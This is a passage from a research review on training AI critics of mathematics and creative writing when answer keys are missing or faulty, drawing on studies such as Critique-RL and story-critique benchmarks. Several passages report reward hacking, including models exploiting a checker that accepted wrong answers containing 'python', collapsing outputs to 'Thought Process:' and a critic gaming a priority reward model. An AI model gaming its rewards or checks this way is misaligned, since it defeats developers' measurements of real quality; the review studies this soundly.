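Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary imitation of 50,000 answers. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

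| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Imitate the original answers | 35.1 |
| Imitate original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| Imitate GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| Learn critiques by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker critic | 52.0 |
| Learn critiques by GPT-4o | 57.1 |

Training the model to criticise the original answers raised its score by 19.3 points, while training it to imitate them made it worse. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, but training on a set of shorter critiques still gave a score of 55.2. With other starting models, critique training beat the best imitation training by 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.5 points for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

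The researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 11% to 33%. In some critiques, GPT-4o rejected good answers. In one, it restated much of a correct explanation and then marked it wrong.

Other critiques missed errors. One answer gave the roots of 43*x*²/5 + 5*x* + 28/5 as (−5 ± *i*√4191)/86, and GPT-4o approved it, although the −5 should be −25. Wang and colleagues noticed the mistake, but the correction in their appendix is also wrong because it keeps an earlier arithmetic error. Anyone can check the roots by substituting them into the expression and seeing whether the result is zero.

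### Why the errors did so little damage

GPT-4o's critiques were sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient, so their errors probably did not teach the model a consistent bias. An inaccurate critique can also contain mostly sound mathematics, as the harsh one did.

The model also could not exploit the critic, as it might have in reinforcement learning, because GPT-4o had written all the critiques before training began. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks in reinforcement learning. In one of them, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Critique Fine-Tuning may therefore tolerate error rates that would make a model worse in reinforcement learning, although the comparison is imperfect because an inaccurate critique can still reach the right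 verdict.

Another explanation is that GPT-4o knew more mathematics than the model it was teaching, and its critiques passed on some of that knowledge. The lower score with GPT-4o-mini fits this. But even training on the weaker critic's comments worked slightly better than training on GPT-4o's own answers, so the critique format seems to have helped too.

The choice of model makes the result look stronger than it is. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark from training with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but the model's earlier training data may have included the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. The 3.5-point lead with DeepSeek-Math-7B is a more reliable estimate of what critiques add.

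Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found smaller gains from Critique Fine-Tuning in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, the later version of the Critique-GRPO paper. With 4,000 training problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on eight benchmarks from 32.0 to 34.8 and the newer Qwen3-8B's from 53.2 to 54.2.

Even so, the results suggest that developers don't have to filter out bad advice when the critic is much better than the drafts, its errors vary and the training data are fixed. Wang and colleagues still used known answers, both to choose the best version of each model during training, with a set of 500 problems, and to show that the method worked. A developer with 50,000 story critiques would not know whether 20% or 60% of them were wrong, or whether the errors all favoured the same kind of story.

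### The gain in general conversation

Critique Fine-Tuning also raised the model's score on MT-Bench from 4.79 to 6.49. MT-Bench is a set of 80 short conversations in which a judge model, normally GPT-4, grades the replies out of ten. The best version trained by imitation scored 5.41, and Qwen's official chat version of the same model scored 5.49. Since most of the critiques concerned mathematics and science, the gain could mean that learning to criticise checkable work also helps with open-ended work.

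The score is weak evidence for that. MT-Bench covers mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as writing and role-play, and Wang and colleagues report only the overall average. The starting model had no training in conversation, so some of the gain may come from learning to explain things in full sentences. The usual judge also comes from the same company as the critic and may give higher scores to answers in the critic's style.

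A second benchmark, IFEval, gives some reason to suspect the judge. It uses a script to check whether a model followed instructions such as a minimum word count, and Critique Fine-Tuning's lead almost disappeared there. It scored 0.335 on the strict measure, compared with 0.333 for the official chat model and 0.328 for the best imitation training. This doesn't show that the judge was wrong, because the two benchmarks measure different skills, but the MT-Bench result can't show that the model became a better writer.

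### Self-correction before and after reasoning models

Learning to write critiques did not make the model good at checking its own work. Wang and colleagues asked it to criticise its answers and try again if it found an error, up to eight times. It solved 77.9% of problems on the MATH benchmark this way, compared with 80.2% when it answered directly. On a problem about how many ways someone can pick one of four bowls and one of four glasses, the model approved an answer of 1 and, on another attempt, rejected the correct answer of 16.

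Much of the difference in scores came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The direct answers used temperature zero, while the self-critique runs needed some randomness to produce new attempts. At equal temperatures, self-critique was between 0.6 and 1.7 points worse on MATH. On a second benchmark, it ranged from 2.3 points worse to 0.5 points better. So self-critique did little harm, but it used more computation and brought no clear benefit.

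In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse when it revised its answers without an answer key. GPT-3.5's score also fell, from 75.9% to 74.7% on a set of school mathematics problems after two rounds of revision. They concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

An answer key also raises scores by letting the model guess again only when it is wrong, which has little to do with critiques. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the key was used to give it up to two more tries at each question it got wrong. Each question has five options, so picking at random among the untried ones would have raised the score to about 88%.

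Having several copies of a model criticise one another did not make up for the lack of an answer key. Huang and colleagues found that a debate using nine responses per problem solved 83.0% of the school maths problems, while a majority vote among nine independent answers solved 88.2%.

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, rewarding them only when a check confirms the final answer. If going back over a calculation leads to more right answers, the model learns to do it more often, and the habit remains after training, when there is no answer key. Zhang and colleagues examined which kinds of reasoning helped models solve problems they had failed before reinforcement learning. Checking and backtracking contributed almost nothing in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen3-8B, which had also learned from examples of expert reasoning, self-reflection as a whole contributed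 noticeably in mathematics, but backtracking and similar attempts at self-correction still added much less, and planning mattered most.

Developers can also directly reward a model for correcting its own answers. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method that does this, in *Critique-RL*. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.5% on MATH after SCoRe training, compared with 49.8% after reinforcement learning on single answers. But the training used answer keys, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to correct its own stories.

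### Where Critique-GRPO uses the known answer

Critique-GRPO trains a model on its own revisions, written in response to critiques. The method uses the answer key to score answers, catch critiques with wrong verdicts and favour correct revisions. In the 2026 version, the model revises only when all its first attempts at a question are wrong according to the key.

To measure what the critiques add, Zhang and colleagues varied the feedback and averaged the results over eight reasoning benchmarks:

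| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Score only (GRPO) | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Score, plus a note that the solution is incorrect | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Score, plus the note and the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Score, plus a step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

The score alone produced most of the improvement. Detailed critiques added another 5.9 points for the older model and 4.5 for the newer one. For Qwen2.5-7B, one-line critiques, which a script can write from the answer key, produced more than half of this extra gain.

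The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy accounted for 1.5 of the 5.9 points, training on a random revision for 0.6, and preferring correct revisions for 0.7. The remaining 3.1 came from giving extra weight to the parts of a revision that the model would have been unlikely to write. These figures are rough because the benchmarks count equally and some are very small. For example, eight more correct answers on a 40-question test account for 2.5 of the 5.9 points.

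Critiques made a clearer difference on problems that the model could not otherwise solve. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed 29% of its training problems in all four attempts. The one-line note helped it solve 7% of these, and adding the right answer did no better. Step-by-step critiques helped it solve 55%. GPT-4o's critiques often included the correct method and sometimes the answer, so they showed the model how to solve the problem as well as where it had gone wrong.

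GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers to these hard problems and 50% of Qwen3-8B's. The failures include badly formed critiques, so its judgement was wrong less often than these figures suggest. Still, it often failed to help, and the answer key kept many of these failures from affecting training.

### Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts

Critique-RL trains the critic instead of the model that answers. Xi and colleagues started with two copies of the same small model. They taught one to answer and revise, and the other to criticise. They then kept the answering model fixed and improved the critic with reinforcement learning.

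At first, the critic received a reward whenever the revision was correct. This made it too cautious, and it tended to leave wrong answers alone. Giving it more credit for fixing a wrong answer than for preserving a right one made it too aggressive, and it spoiled right answers. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, but worse at recognising the other.

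Critique-RL solves this by checking the critic's verdict separately. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the draft matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, it also receives a reward when the revision is correct. A penalty keeps it close to the first-stage critic to preserve its ability to judge drafts.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B on three mathematics benchmarks were:

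| | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a critic | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Accuracy with an imitation-trained critic | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy with Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Correct verdicts by the imitation-trained critic | 67.6% | 79.4% | 68.7% |
| Correct verdicts with Critique-RL | 85.2% | 90.4% | 78.1% |

On average, the critic raised accuracy by 9.0 points on these benchmarks and by 5.7 points on two others it had not trained on. The extra computation doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers instead trained the answering model with reinforcement learning and took a majority vote among 12 of its answers, it reached only 56.8% on MATH.

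The table also shows how often critics err when answers are easy to check. The imitation-trained critic misjudged nearly a third of the MATH answers, and its advice made AQuA results worse. Even after training with the answer key, the critic misjudged about one MATH answer in seven.

Removing the reward for correct verdicts from only the second stage lowered accuracy modestly. With a smaller model, accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.3% on MATH and from 56.7% to 53.5% on AQuA. These runs also lacked the penalty that preserves the critic's judgement, so the missing reward may not account for the whole drop.

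Better verdicts do not always lead to much better revisions. Xi and colleagues also paired their critics with a stronger reasoning model on TheoremQA, a benchmark of university-level problems. The imitation-trained critic judged only 24.4% of the answers correctly, but revision still raised the model's accuracy from 21.6% to 29.8%. The critic trained with Critique-RL judged 51.1% correctly, yet accuracy after revision was only slightly higher, at 30.4%. Most of the gain probably came from having a second attempt.

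The researchers then tried the method on news summaries, which have no answer key. A reward model scored each summary, and the critic learned to predict these scores and suggest changes that raised them. After training, the critic's predictions were much closer to the reward model's scores, and the revised summaries scored 20.8 on average, up from 19.9 with an untrained critic. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores. The experiment therefore shows that the critic learned what the reward model scores highly, but readers would have to judge the summaries to establish whether they improved.

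### Training with a missing or faulty check

The most direct test is to run the same training with and without the answer key, as Zhang and colleagues did in the 2025 version of their work, using Qwen3-8B as its own critic. The model reached an average of 68.1 when it had the key while judging its answers, and 66.1 when it didn't. The lower score was still well above its starting score of 53.2 and better than the 63.8 it reached with ordinary GRPO and a key. Removing the key lowered the average by only two points, so a capable model can gain a good deal from its own judgement in mathematics.

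That run had only about 300 training steps, and the benefit may not last. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments on large training sets in which models learned from rewards they generated themselves. Every such reward eventually led to collapse, within about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, which treated the model's most common answer to each question as correct, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in some 260 steps, while the training score kept rising. A little outside checking can prevent this. In one study, correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough, provided the researchers chose those problems carefully.

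Other researchers kept the check but added errors to it. Gupta and Joshi report that in a Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, a small model solved 20.8% of new problems after training with accurate tests. When the tests rewarded correct programs only 30 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, the model solved 16.0% if most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% if most were approvals of incorrect ones.

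Larger models seem to tolerate moderate noise well. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that corrupting the rewards for up to 20% of answer groups lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's coding score by less than one percentage point, and corrupting 30% lowered it by about two. The test had only 90 problems, so the true losses could be larger. Gupta and Joshi also report that corrupting the rewards for just 10% of individual answers, instead of whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

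The training algorithm matters as well. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a check that examines ten features of each output. With random errors in 5% of these judgements, the model's true score was 0.82, close to its level with an accurate check. With errors in 15% of them, which affect about four outputs in five, the score fell to 0.68. Without the cap on how much a single update can gain, the same 15% error rate lowered the score to 0.08.

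Errors in a correctness check are much more dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them than when they are random. In an arithmetic experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the check also accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger of this kind worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. In another run, a judge model tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". A model could exploit a judge that favours stories with morals just as easily.

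## Why useful critiques of creative writing are hard to produce

Identifying the mistaken step is most of what a critique of a wrong calculation needs to do. But most drafts of a story have several weaknesses, and fixing some of them barely improves the story. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) therefore sets three requirements for a constructive critique: it addresses the story's most serious problem (priority), it fits this story and not others (specificity), and following its suggestions improves the story (actionability).

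### One story, several critiques

A 100-word draft of the library story might read:

> Margaret put the book on the counter. It was a guide to garden birds, due back in March 1984. The librarian, who looked about twenty-five, opened the cover and found the date card. "I've brought money for the fine," Margaret said, and held out an envelope. The librarian laughed and told her to keep it. She hunted through a drawer for a rubber stamp, then pressed it onto the card. Outside, it was raining. Margaret waited under the porch with two schoolboys until the bus came. She felt, for the first time in forty years, that she had been forgiven.

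A critique of this draft can be accurate and still help very little:

| Critique | Why it helps little |
|---|---|
| The story needs more emotional depth. | This is probably true, but it fits almost any short story and suggests no particular change. |
| "She hunted" could refer to either woman. Write "The librarian hunted". | The writer can fix this in seconds, and few readers will notice. |
| Describe the smell of wet coats under the porch. | The detail is easy to add, but it takes words from a 100-word story and gives them to a scene that does no work. |

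A better critique would point out that nothing explains why a bird guide has troubled Margaret for forty years, so the story hasn't prepared readers for the feeling in the last sentence. But the writer could deal with this in several ways. They could add that Margaret borrowed the book for her father in the week he died. They could cut the last sentence and leave readers to wonder about the envelope. Or they could make the story a comedy about a woman who wants to be punished and can't find anyone to do it.

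Any of these could make a good story, but they don't work together, because explaining the guilt spoils the mystery and the father's death spoils the joke. Two critics could recommend different versions without either being mistaken. A reader who enjoys mystery might even deny that the unexplained guilt is a problem. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that the most critical issue can depend on what the author intends.

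### Stories with planted faults

In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made three damaged copies of each of 326 very short stories, so that they knew each copy's fault in advance. They deleted a random sentence from one copy, swapped two neighbouring sentences in another, and machine-translated the third into German and back ten times. In one story, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take a group photograph, and the stranger agrees. In the translated copy, the stranger's agreement becomes "You hesitated". In the swapped copy, the family calls the photograph its favourite before the stranger has agreed to take it.

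Eight language models critiqued the original and damaged stories in response to several different prompts. People then rated 1,920 of the critiques, with three raters for each. The table gives average ratings for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Specific to the story | Addresses real weaknesses | Addresses the biggest problem | Addresses the planted damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
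| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The models' critiques were usually specific to the story, and much of their content was correct, but the models were worse at finding the main fault. Across the eight models, critiques scored 0.58 for addressing damage from translation, but only 0.38 for swapped sentences and 0.37 for deleted ones. Translation leaves odd wording that a critic can see, whereas a critic can notice a missing sentence only by working out what the story should have contained.

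The scores for finding a story's biggest problem are too low for some critiques, because a critique scored zero if the rater saw no big problem in the story, however sensible the critique was. They are too generous to lists of comments, which got full credit if any one comment addressed the biggest problem. The researchers were surprised that critiques scored 0.72 when the prompt asked for a list and suggested kinds of fault to look for, but 0.44 when it asked the model to find the one problem in the text. This is probably because a list gives the model several guesses. A writer who gets a list still has to work out which comment matters.

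The models could also reply that a story was perfect. They did so for 23% of the undamaged stories and 21% of those with a missing sentence, so the deletions barely affected how often they gave this reply. When a model called a story perfect, raters agreed 58% of the time if the story was undamaged and 42% of the time if a sentence was missing.

The raters wrote their own comments before they saw the models' critiques. They found nothing wrong more often than the models did, and they paid more attention to grammar and coherence. The models' critiques more often addressed style or suggested additions and cuts, and some called fables unrealistic because the animals talked.

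Deliberately adding faults to stories makes critiques of them largely checkable, as it did for critiques of the misleading summaries that Saunders and colleagues used. People still have to judge whether a comment identifies the added fault, and the raters agreed only moderately on this.

The method rewards critics for recovering the original story rather than for improving the damaged one. Suppose a finished version of Margaret's story mentioned her father, and a researcher deleted that sentence. A critic that asked why the book mattered so much would get credit, but one that suggested a comedy would get none, even if the comedy was the better story. Moving sentences around also can't create a dull premise or a borrowed voice. Rashkin and colleagues warn that results may differ for longer stories and for faults that writers introduce themselves. The models are also several generations old,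 and current ones would probably find more of the planted faults.

### Training a critic on people's ratings

Stahl and colleagues used the 1,920 rated critiques to train three reward models, one for each requirement. Each is a small language model that takes a story and a critique and predicts the rating people would give the critique. For the actionability model, they used the ratings of whether a critique addressed real weaknesses.

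The table compares how well the original raters agreed with one another and how well the reward models predicted people's ratings. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| | Priority | Specificity | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the original raters (alpha) | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Reward model's correlation with the original ratings | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
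| Reward model's correlation with new ratings by other people | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

By every measure, priority is the hardest quality to score. Judging by squared correlations, predictions account for about 75% of the variation in the original ratings for specificity but only 29% for priority. A judge can easily see that a critique mentioning Margaret and the bird guide is specific to this story, but to tell whether it identifies the main problem, the judge has to compare the fault it names with all the faults it leaves out. The raters often disagreed about priority, which limits how well any model can predict their ratings.

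The researchers then used the reward models to train critics with a variant of GRPO. They started with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and used 908 training stories from each of three collections, with average story lengths ranging from 62 to 735 words across the collections. The critic wrote eight critiques of each story, and the reward for each critique was the average of its three scores. This method needs no expert critiques to imitate and no revised stories. But because the scores are averaged, a critique that misses the main problem can offset its low priority score with a higher score on another criterion. For example, scores of 0.4 for priority, 1.0 for specificity and 0.7 for actionability earn the same reward as 0.7 for each.

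Five native English speakers with experience of writing or editing rated 600 critiques from four critics on a five-point scale:

| Critic | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on all three scores | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
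| Gemma 2 9B trained on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

These readers clearly judged the critiques to be better after training. A small model trained without an answer key wrote critiques that people preferred to those of a much more widely used commercial model. This is good evidence against the strong claim that critics can't improve without a correctness check.

However, the training did not teach the critic to find the main problem. For the critic trained on all three scores, the reward model's average priority score rose from 0.67 to 0.87 across the three collections, while people's rating barely changed, from 4.23 to 4.24. The critic trained on actionability alone got a lower priority score from the reward model, 0.83, but a higher rating from people. Training on all three scores apparently taught the critic to write what the reward model associated with an important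 problem, which is a mild form of reward hacking.

Similarly, a critic trained on priority alone had the highest priority score on the stories from Rashkin and colleagues, at 0.97, but it came last when three larger language models compared its critiques with those of seven other versions of Gemma. No people rated this critic.

Stahl and colleagues conclude that how constructive a critique seems depends mainly on how actionable it is. Ratings of constructiveness had a rank correlation of 0.56 with ratings of actionability, compared with 0.45 for priority and 0.23 for specificity. But two features of the study favour this result. Almost all the critiques were highly specific, so differences in specificity could have little effect on the overall rating. The instructions to raters also said that the best critiques, in part, give the author "a clear path forward", which is close to the definition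 of actionability.

The raters also did not try out the advice. They scored actionability by how clearly a critique told the author what to do, whereas the original raters had judged whether it addressed a real weakness. Clear advice can still be wrong, as a sample screen from the study shows. It contains four critiques of a three-sentence story that includes the line "The marathon came and went without Bob." Two of them object that this sentence is in the passive voice and suggest "Bob missed the marathon" instead. Both are specific and easy to follow, but the sentence is already active, which is easy to check, and the replacement loses its dry humour. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that no part of their reward checks accuracy, although their raters gave few of the trained critic's comments the lowest overall score.

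### Scoring a critique by the revision

Another way to score a critique is to follow its advice and see whether the text improves. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, do this by having a model write *M* revisions in response to each critique *c*. A judge compares each revision with the draft and gives it a score *s* of 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the draft is better. The critique's utility is the average:

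utility(*c*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) / *M*

The researchers used five revisions and had the judge compare each one with the draft twice, swapping the order to cancel out any position preference. If the revisions win seven of the ten comparisons and lose three, the utility is 0.7. Training then makes high-utility critiques more likely. Nobody has to decide whether a critique found the main problem, because a vague or trivial comment should produce little improvement.

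Yu and colleagues compared this critic with one trained on a judge's direct preferences between critiques. People then compared revisions based on the two critics' advice. The table subtracts the share of comparisons that the utility-trained critic lost from the share that it won:

| Task | Lead of the critic trained on utility |
|---|---|
| Code | +52.5 points |
| Mathematics | +37.5 points |
| Question answering | +10 points |
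| Summaries | +10 points |
| Conversation | −7.5 points |

With only 40 comparisons per task, the differences for the last three tasks could easily be due to chance. Training on utility clearly beat training on preferences for tasks where a revision can be right or wrong, but there is little sign of an advantage elsewhere. Compared with the same critic before any training, however, the critic trained on utility had a lead of 32.5 points for both conversation and summaries, but only 12.5 for code. The researchers did not test this training on fiction. They found that the critiques people liked best did not reliably lead to better revisions. The critic trained on direct preferences tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions.

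For a story, this method has the judge assess the revision instead of the critique. The judge decides whether the version with Margaret's father is better than the draft, not whether her guilt needs explaining. Comparing two finished stories may be easier, but it is still a matter of taste. A judge that prefers characters with sad pasts will reward every critique that suggests one. In mathematics, the revision can be checked against an answer key, as in Critique-RL.

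An earlier version of the idea had trouble even with a marking scheme. In *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a critic for economics essays by having language models play students who revise their work, while GPT-4 marked the revised essays using the course rubric. The researchers checked ten essays by hand and found that real students made an average of 4.5 changes that the feedback had asked for and 1.4 that it had not. The simulated students that followed the most advice made 3.6 requested changes and 4.1 others, so a better mark might have had little to do with the critique. The researchers considered GPT-4's marks close to the instructors', but the mean squared error they reported implies a typical difference of about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

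### Whether the critique caused the improvement

A writer may improve a text by revising it without any advice. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that includes stories, poems, reports and product comparisons. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts under four conditions, and the benchmark's automatic evaluator scored the results out of 100. The original drafts averaged 72.33.

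| What the writer received | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| A critique of this text | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement came from simply revising again. The rest depended on the right critique for the text, so critiques can contain useful information about writing even without a correctness check. But the gain is small and depends on the evaluator's idea of good writing.

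The matching critiques came from a critic that Kim and colleagues trained with a new reward. A judge model reads the task, draft, critique and revision together, then gives a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique identified a real weakness, the writer followed it and that part of the text improved. A critic trained only on whether the revision was better produced a gain of 2.11 points, and one trained only on the apparent quality of the critique produced 1.90. An untrained critic with about 15 times as many parameters produced only 1.49.

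This reward gives less credit for improvements unrelated to the critique, but the judge still has to decide what counts as a real weakness. To test the judge, the researchers had a model from another company score the same critiques. Counting ties as agreement, the two models chose the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts. This agreement makes it less likely that the scores reflect one model's quirks, but both models could share a mistaken preference.

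The experiments also showed that a critique's value depends on the model revising the text. In one example, Qwen3-8B revised a martial-arts story about calligraphy. A critic of the same size suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and Qwen3-8B made most of these changes. A critic four times as large asked for a coordinated redesign of the story's symbols, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. A judge rated the larger critic's advice higher, at 9.00 out of 10 compared with 8.33. But Qwen3-8B used only scattered pieces of that advice, and scored 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

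The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, but averages over 1,000 prompts show the same pattern. When Qwen3-8B revised its own drafts, the larger critic's comments looked slightly better than the smaller critic's, but Qwen3-8B followed them slightly less closely, and the texts improved by only 0.09 points more on a 10-point scale. Using a larger model as the writer with the same critique added 0.31 points.

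Training a critic to suit its writer therefore makes sense, but it may teach the critic to favor small repairs. If a story's main fault is its premise, the right advice is to start again. A weak writer will probably follow that advice badly, and the critic will then get a low score even though its advice was right. Kim and colleagues try to limit this problem by updating the critic as the writer improves.

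### Critiques that are easier to write and harder to judge

An older benchmark, *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), suggests that models may be better at critiquing open-ended work than at critiquing mathematics. It tested 35 models on nine tasks and calls five of them subjective: translation, conversation, question answering, summaries and avoiding harmful answers. The other four cover mathematics and code. GPT-4 scored the critiques out of 10 by comparing them with reference critiques that people had reviewed and corrected.

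| | Subjective tasks | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for models' critiques (out of 10) | 4.92 | 3.19 |
| Correlation between models' and people's ratings of critiques (perfect agreement = 100) | 3.12 | 23.06 |

The critiques of subjective work scored much higher, although a simple link between checkability and good critiques would predict the opposite. Mathematics can be hard to critique because a useful comment must find the specific step that is wrong. A summary usually offers several things to comment on, and many of the possible comments are reasonable.

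But when the models rated critiques of subjective work, their ratings were almost unrelated to those of human experts. The same variety of acceptable comments may explain this, since it makes plausible critiques easy to write but hard to rank. Training a critic requires reliable rankings, because they determine which critiques the model learns to imitate.

Both rows are averages over models from 2024 or earlier, many of them weak. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a correlation of 62.90 with people's ratings across all nine tasks. The models were also given a reference critique, which a developer would not usually have for a new story. In a smaller test, removing the references lowered GPT-4 Turbo's correlation from 66.18 to 47.26. None of the subjective tasks was fiction, where reference critiques would be harder to agree on.

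Lan and colleagues also had the models revise answers with and without critiques. On subjective tasks, revisions averaged 5.16 out of 10 without a critique, 5.48 with the model's own critique and 7.12 with a critique that people had checked. The models' own critiques therefore produced about a sixth of the improvement that the human-checked ones did. The scores may exaggerate the value of the human-checked critiques, because GPT-4 marked the revisions against reference answers written with those same critiques in view. On mathematics and code, the models' own critiques slightly lowered the share of correct revisions, from 14.44% to 13.01%, while the human-checked critiques raised it to 43.66%.

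## How far people and models agree on which writing is better

The argument against relying on critiques for fiction depends on the assumption that a judgement about a story is only an opinion, which a second judgement can't correct. That would be true if readers' opinions had nothing in common. How much they have in common is partly a philosophical question about what could count as a standard, and partly something researchers can measure.

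### Two philosophers on standards of taste

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of feeling, but denied that everyone's feelings are equally good guides to it. He thought some people notice finer differences than others, have more practice, have compared more works and are less prejudiced. For Hume, the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such critics.

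Hume illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The onlookers laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key confirms what the men tasted, but not that a hint of leather makes a wine worse. Hume would likewise have left good critics to judge whether the contradiction about Dr Watson's wound spoils the novels.

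Hume accepted that good critics would still differ because of their age, temperament and the customs of their country. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, and neither preference would be a mistake. A confident verdict can also change with time. Hume thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan alongside the essayist Joseph Addison, but Bunyan is now much more widely read.

On Hume's view, a rubric gets its authority from the judgment of good critics. It is useful if it predicts what they would decide, and a developer can find that out only by asking some of them.

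Frank Sibley's "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) gives a reason to expect rubrics to fall short. It distinguishes features that anyone with normal senses and intelligence can notice, such as pale colours or a rhyme, from aesthetic qualities such as delicacy or balance, which take some sensitivity to perceive. The aesthetic qualities depend on the ordinary features, but no list of ordinary features guarantees one. Pale colours and thin curves may make one vase delicate and another insipid. Ordinary features can only rule a quality out; a picture painted only in pale pastels, for example, can't be garish.

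A rubric for the story about Margaret's library book could require that the last sentence avoid naming her feelings. Most judges would agree on whether a story meets that requirement, but a story that does might be moving or merely cold. Requiring that the ending be moving would help only judges who can already tell whether it is. A rubric can therefore help judges catch some failures, but meeting it doesn't prove that a story succeeds.

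Sibley also wrote that when critics can't prove a point, they draw attention to particular details until the reader perceives the quality too. Such a critique works if the reader comes to see what the critic saw, whether or not it follows from a rule.

Sibley's claim is about guarantees, but a prediction can be useful without being certain. A reward model could learn to predict the verdicts of Hume's critics without anyone writing down what makes a story good, provided that the critics agree often enough for their verdicts to form a pattern.

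### How often readers agree

Readers agreed little in a famous 1961 study of essay grading, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*. Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton had 53 readers from six fields, including English teachers, scientists and lawyers, sort 300 student essays into nine grades without any criteria. About a third of the essays (101) received every grade from 1 to 9, and every essay received at least five different grades. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31. Some readers mainly rewarded ideas, while others cared more about organisation, spelling and grammar, choice of words, or personal style.

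The average of many readers is much more stable than this suggests. If the typical correlation between two readers is *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the average grades of two similar panels of *k* readers:

reliability = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

With *r* = 0.31, a panel's reliability is 0.69 with five readers, 0.82 with ten and 0.96 with 53. A second panel of 53 readers from the same fields would therefore have ranked the essays in almost the same order. Hume's standard also requires that the readers be good critics, which this reliability doesn't show.

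The psychologist Teresa Amabile used this fact to build a method for measuring creativity. In her consensual assessment technique (1982), people who know a field independently rate a set of works. They receive no definition of creativity and compare the works with one another instead of with an ideal. If the ratings agree well enough, the average rating of each work is its creativity score.

Researchers who use the technique often report high agreement, but they usually mean the reliability of the whole panel. Ten judges can reach a reliability of 0.90 even when the average correlation between pairs of judges is only 0.47. A developer who asks one person to judge each story gets a reliability closer to 0.47.

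Professional editors may agree more about where a text is weak than about whether it is bad. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied "slop", a popular term for generic, low-quality text of the kind associated with AI. Three copy-editors read the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to search queries, decided whether each text was slop, and then marked the passages with faults. In the articles, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with another's.

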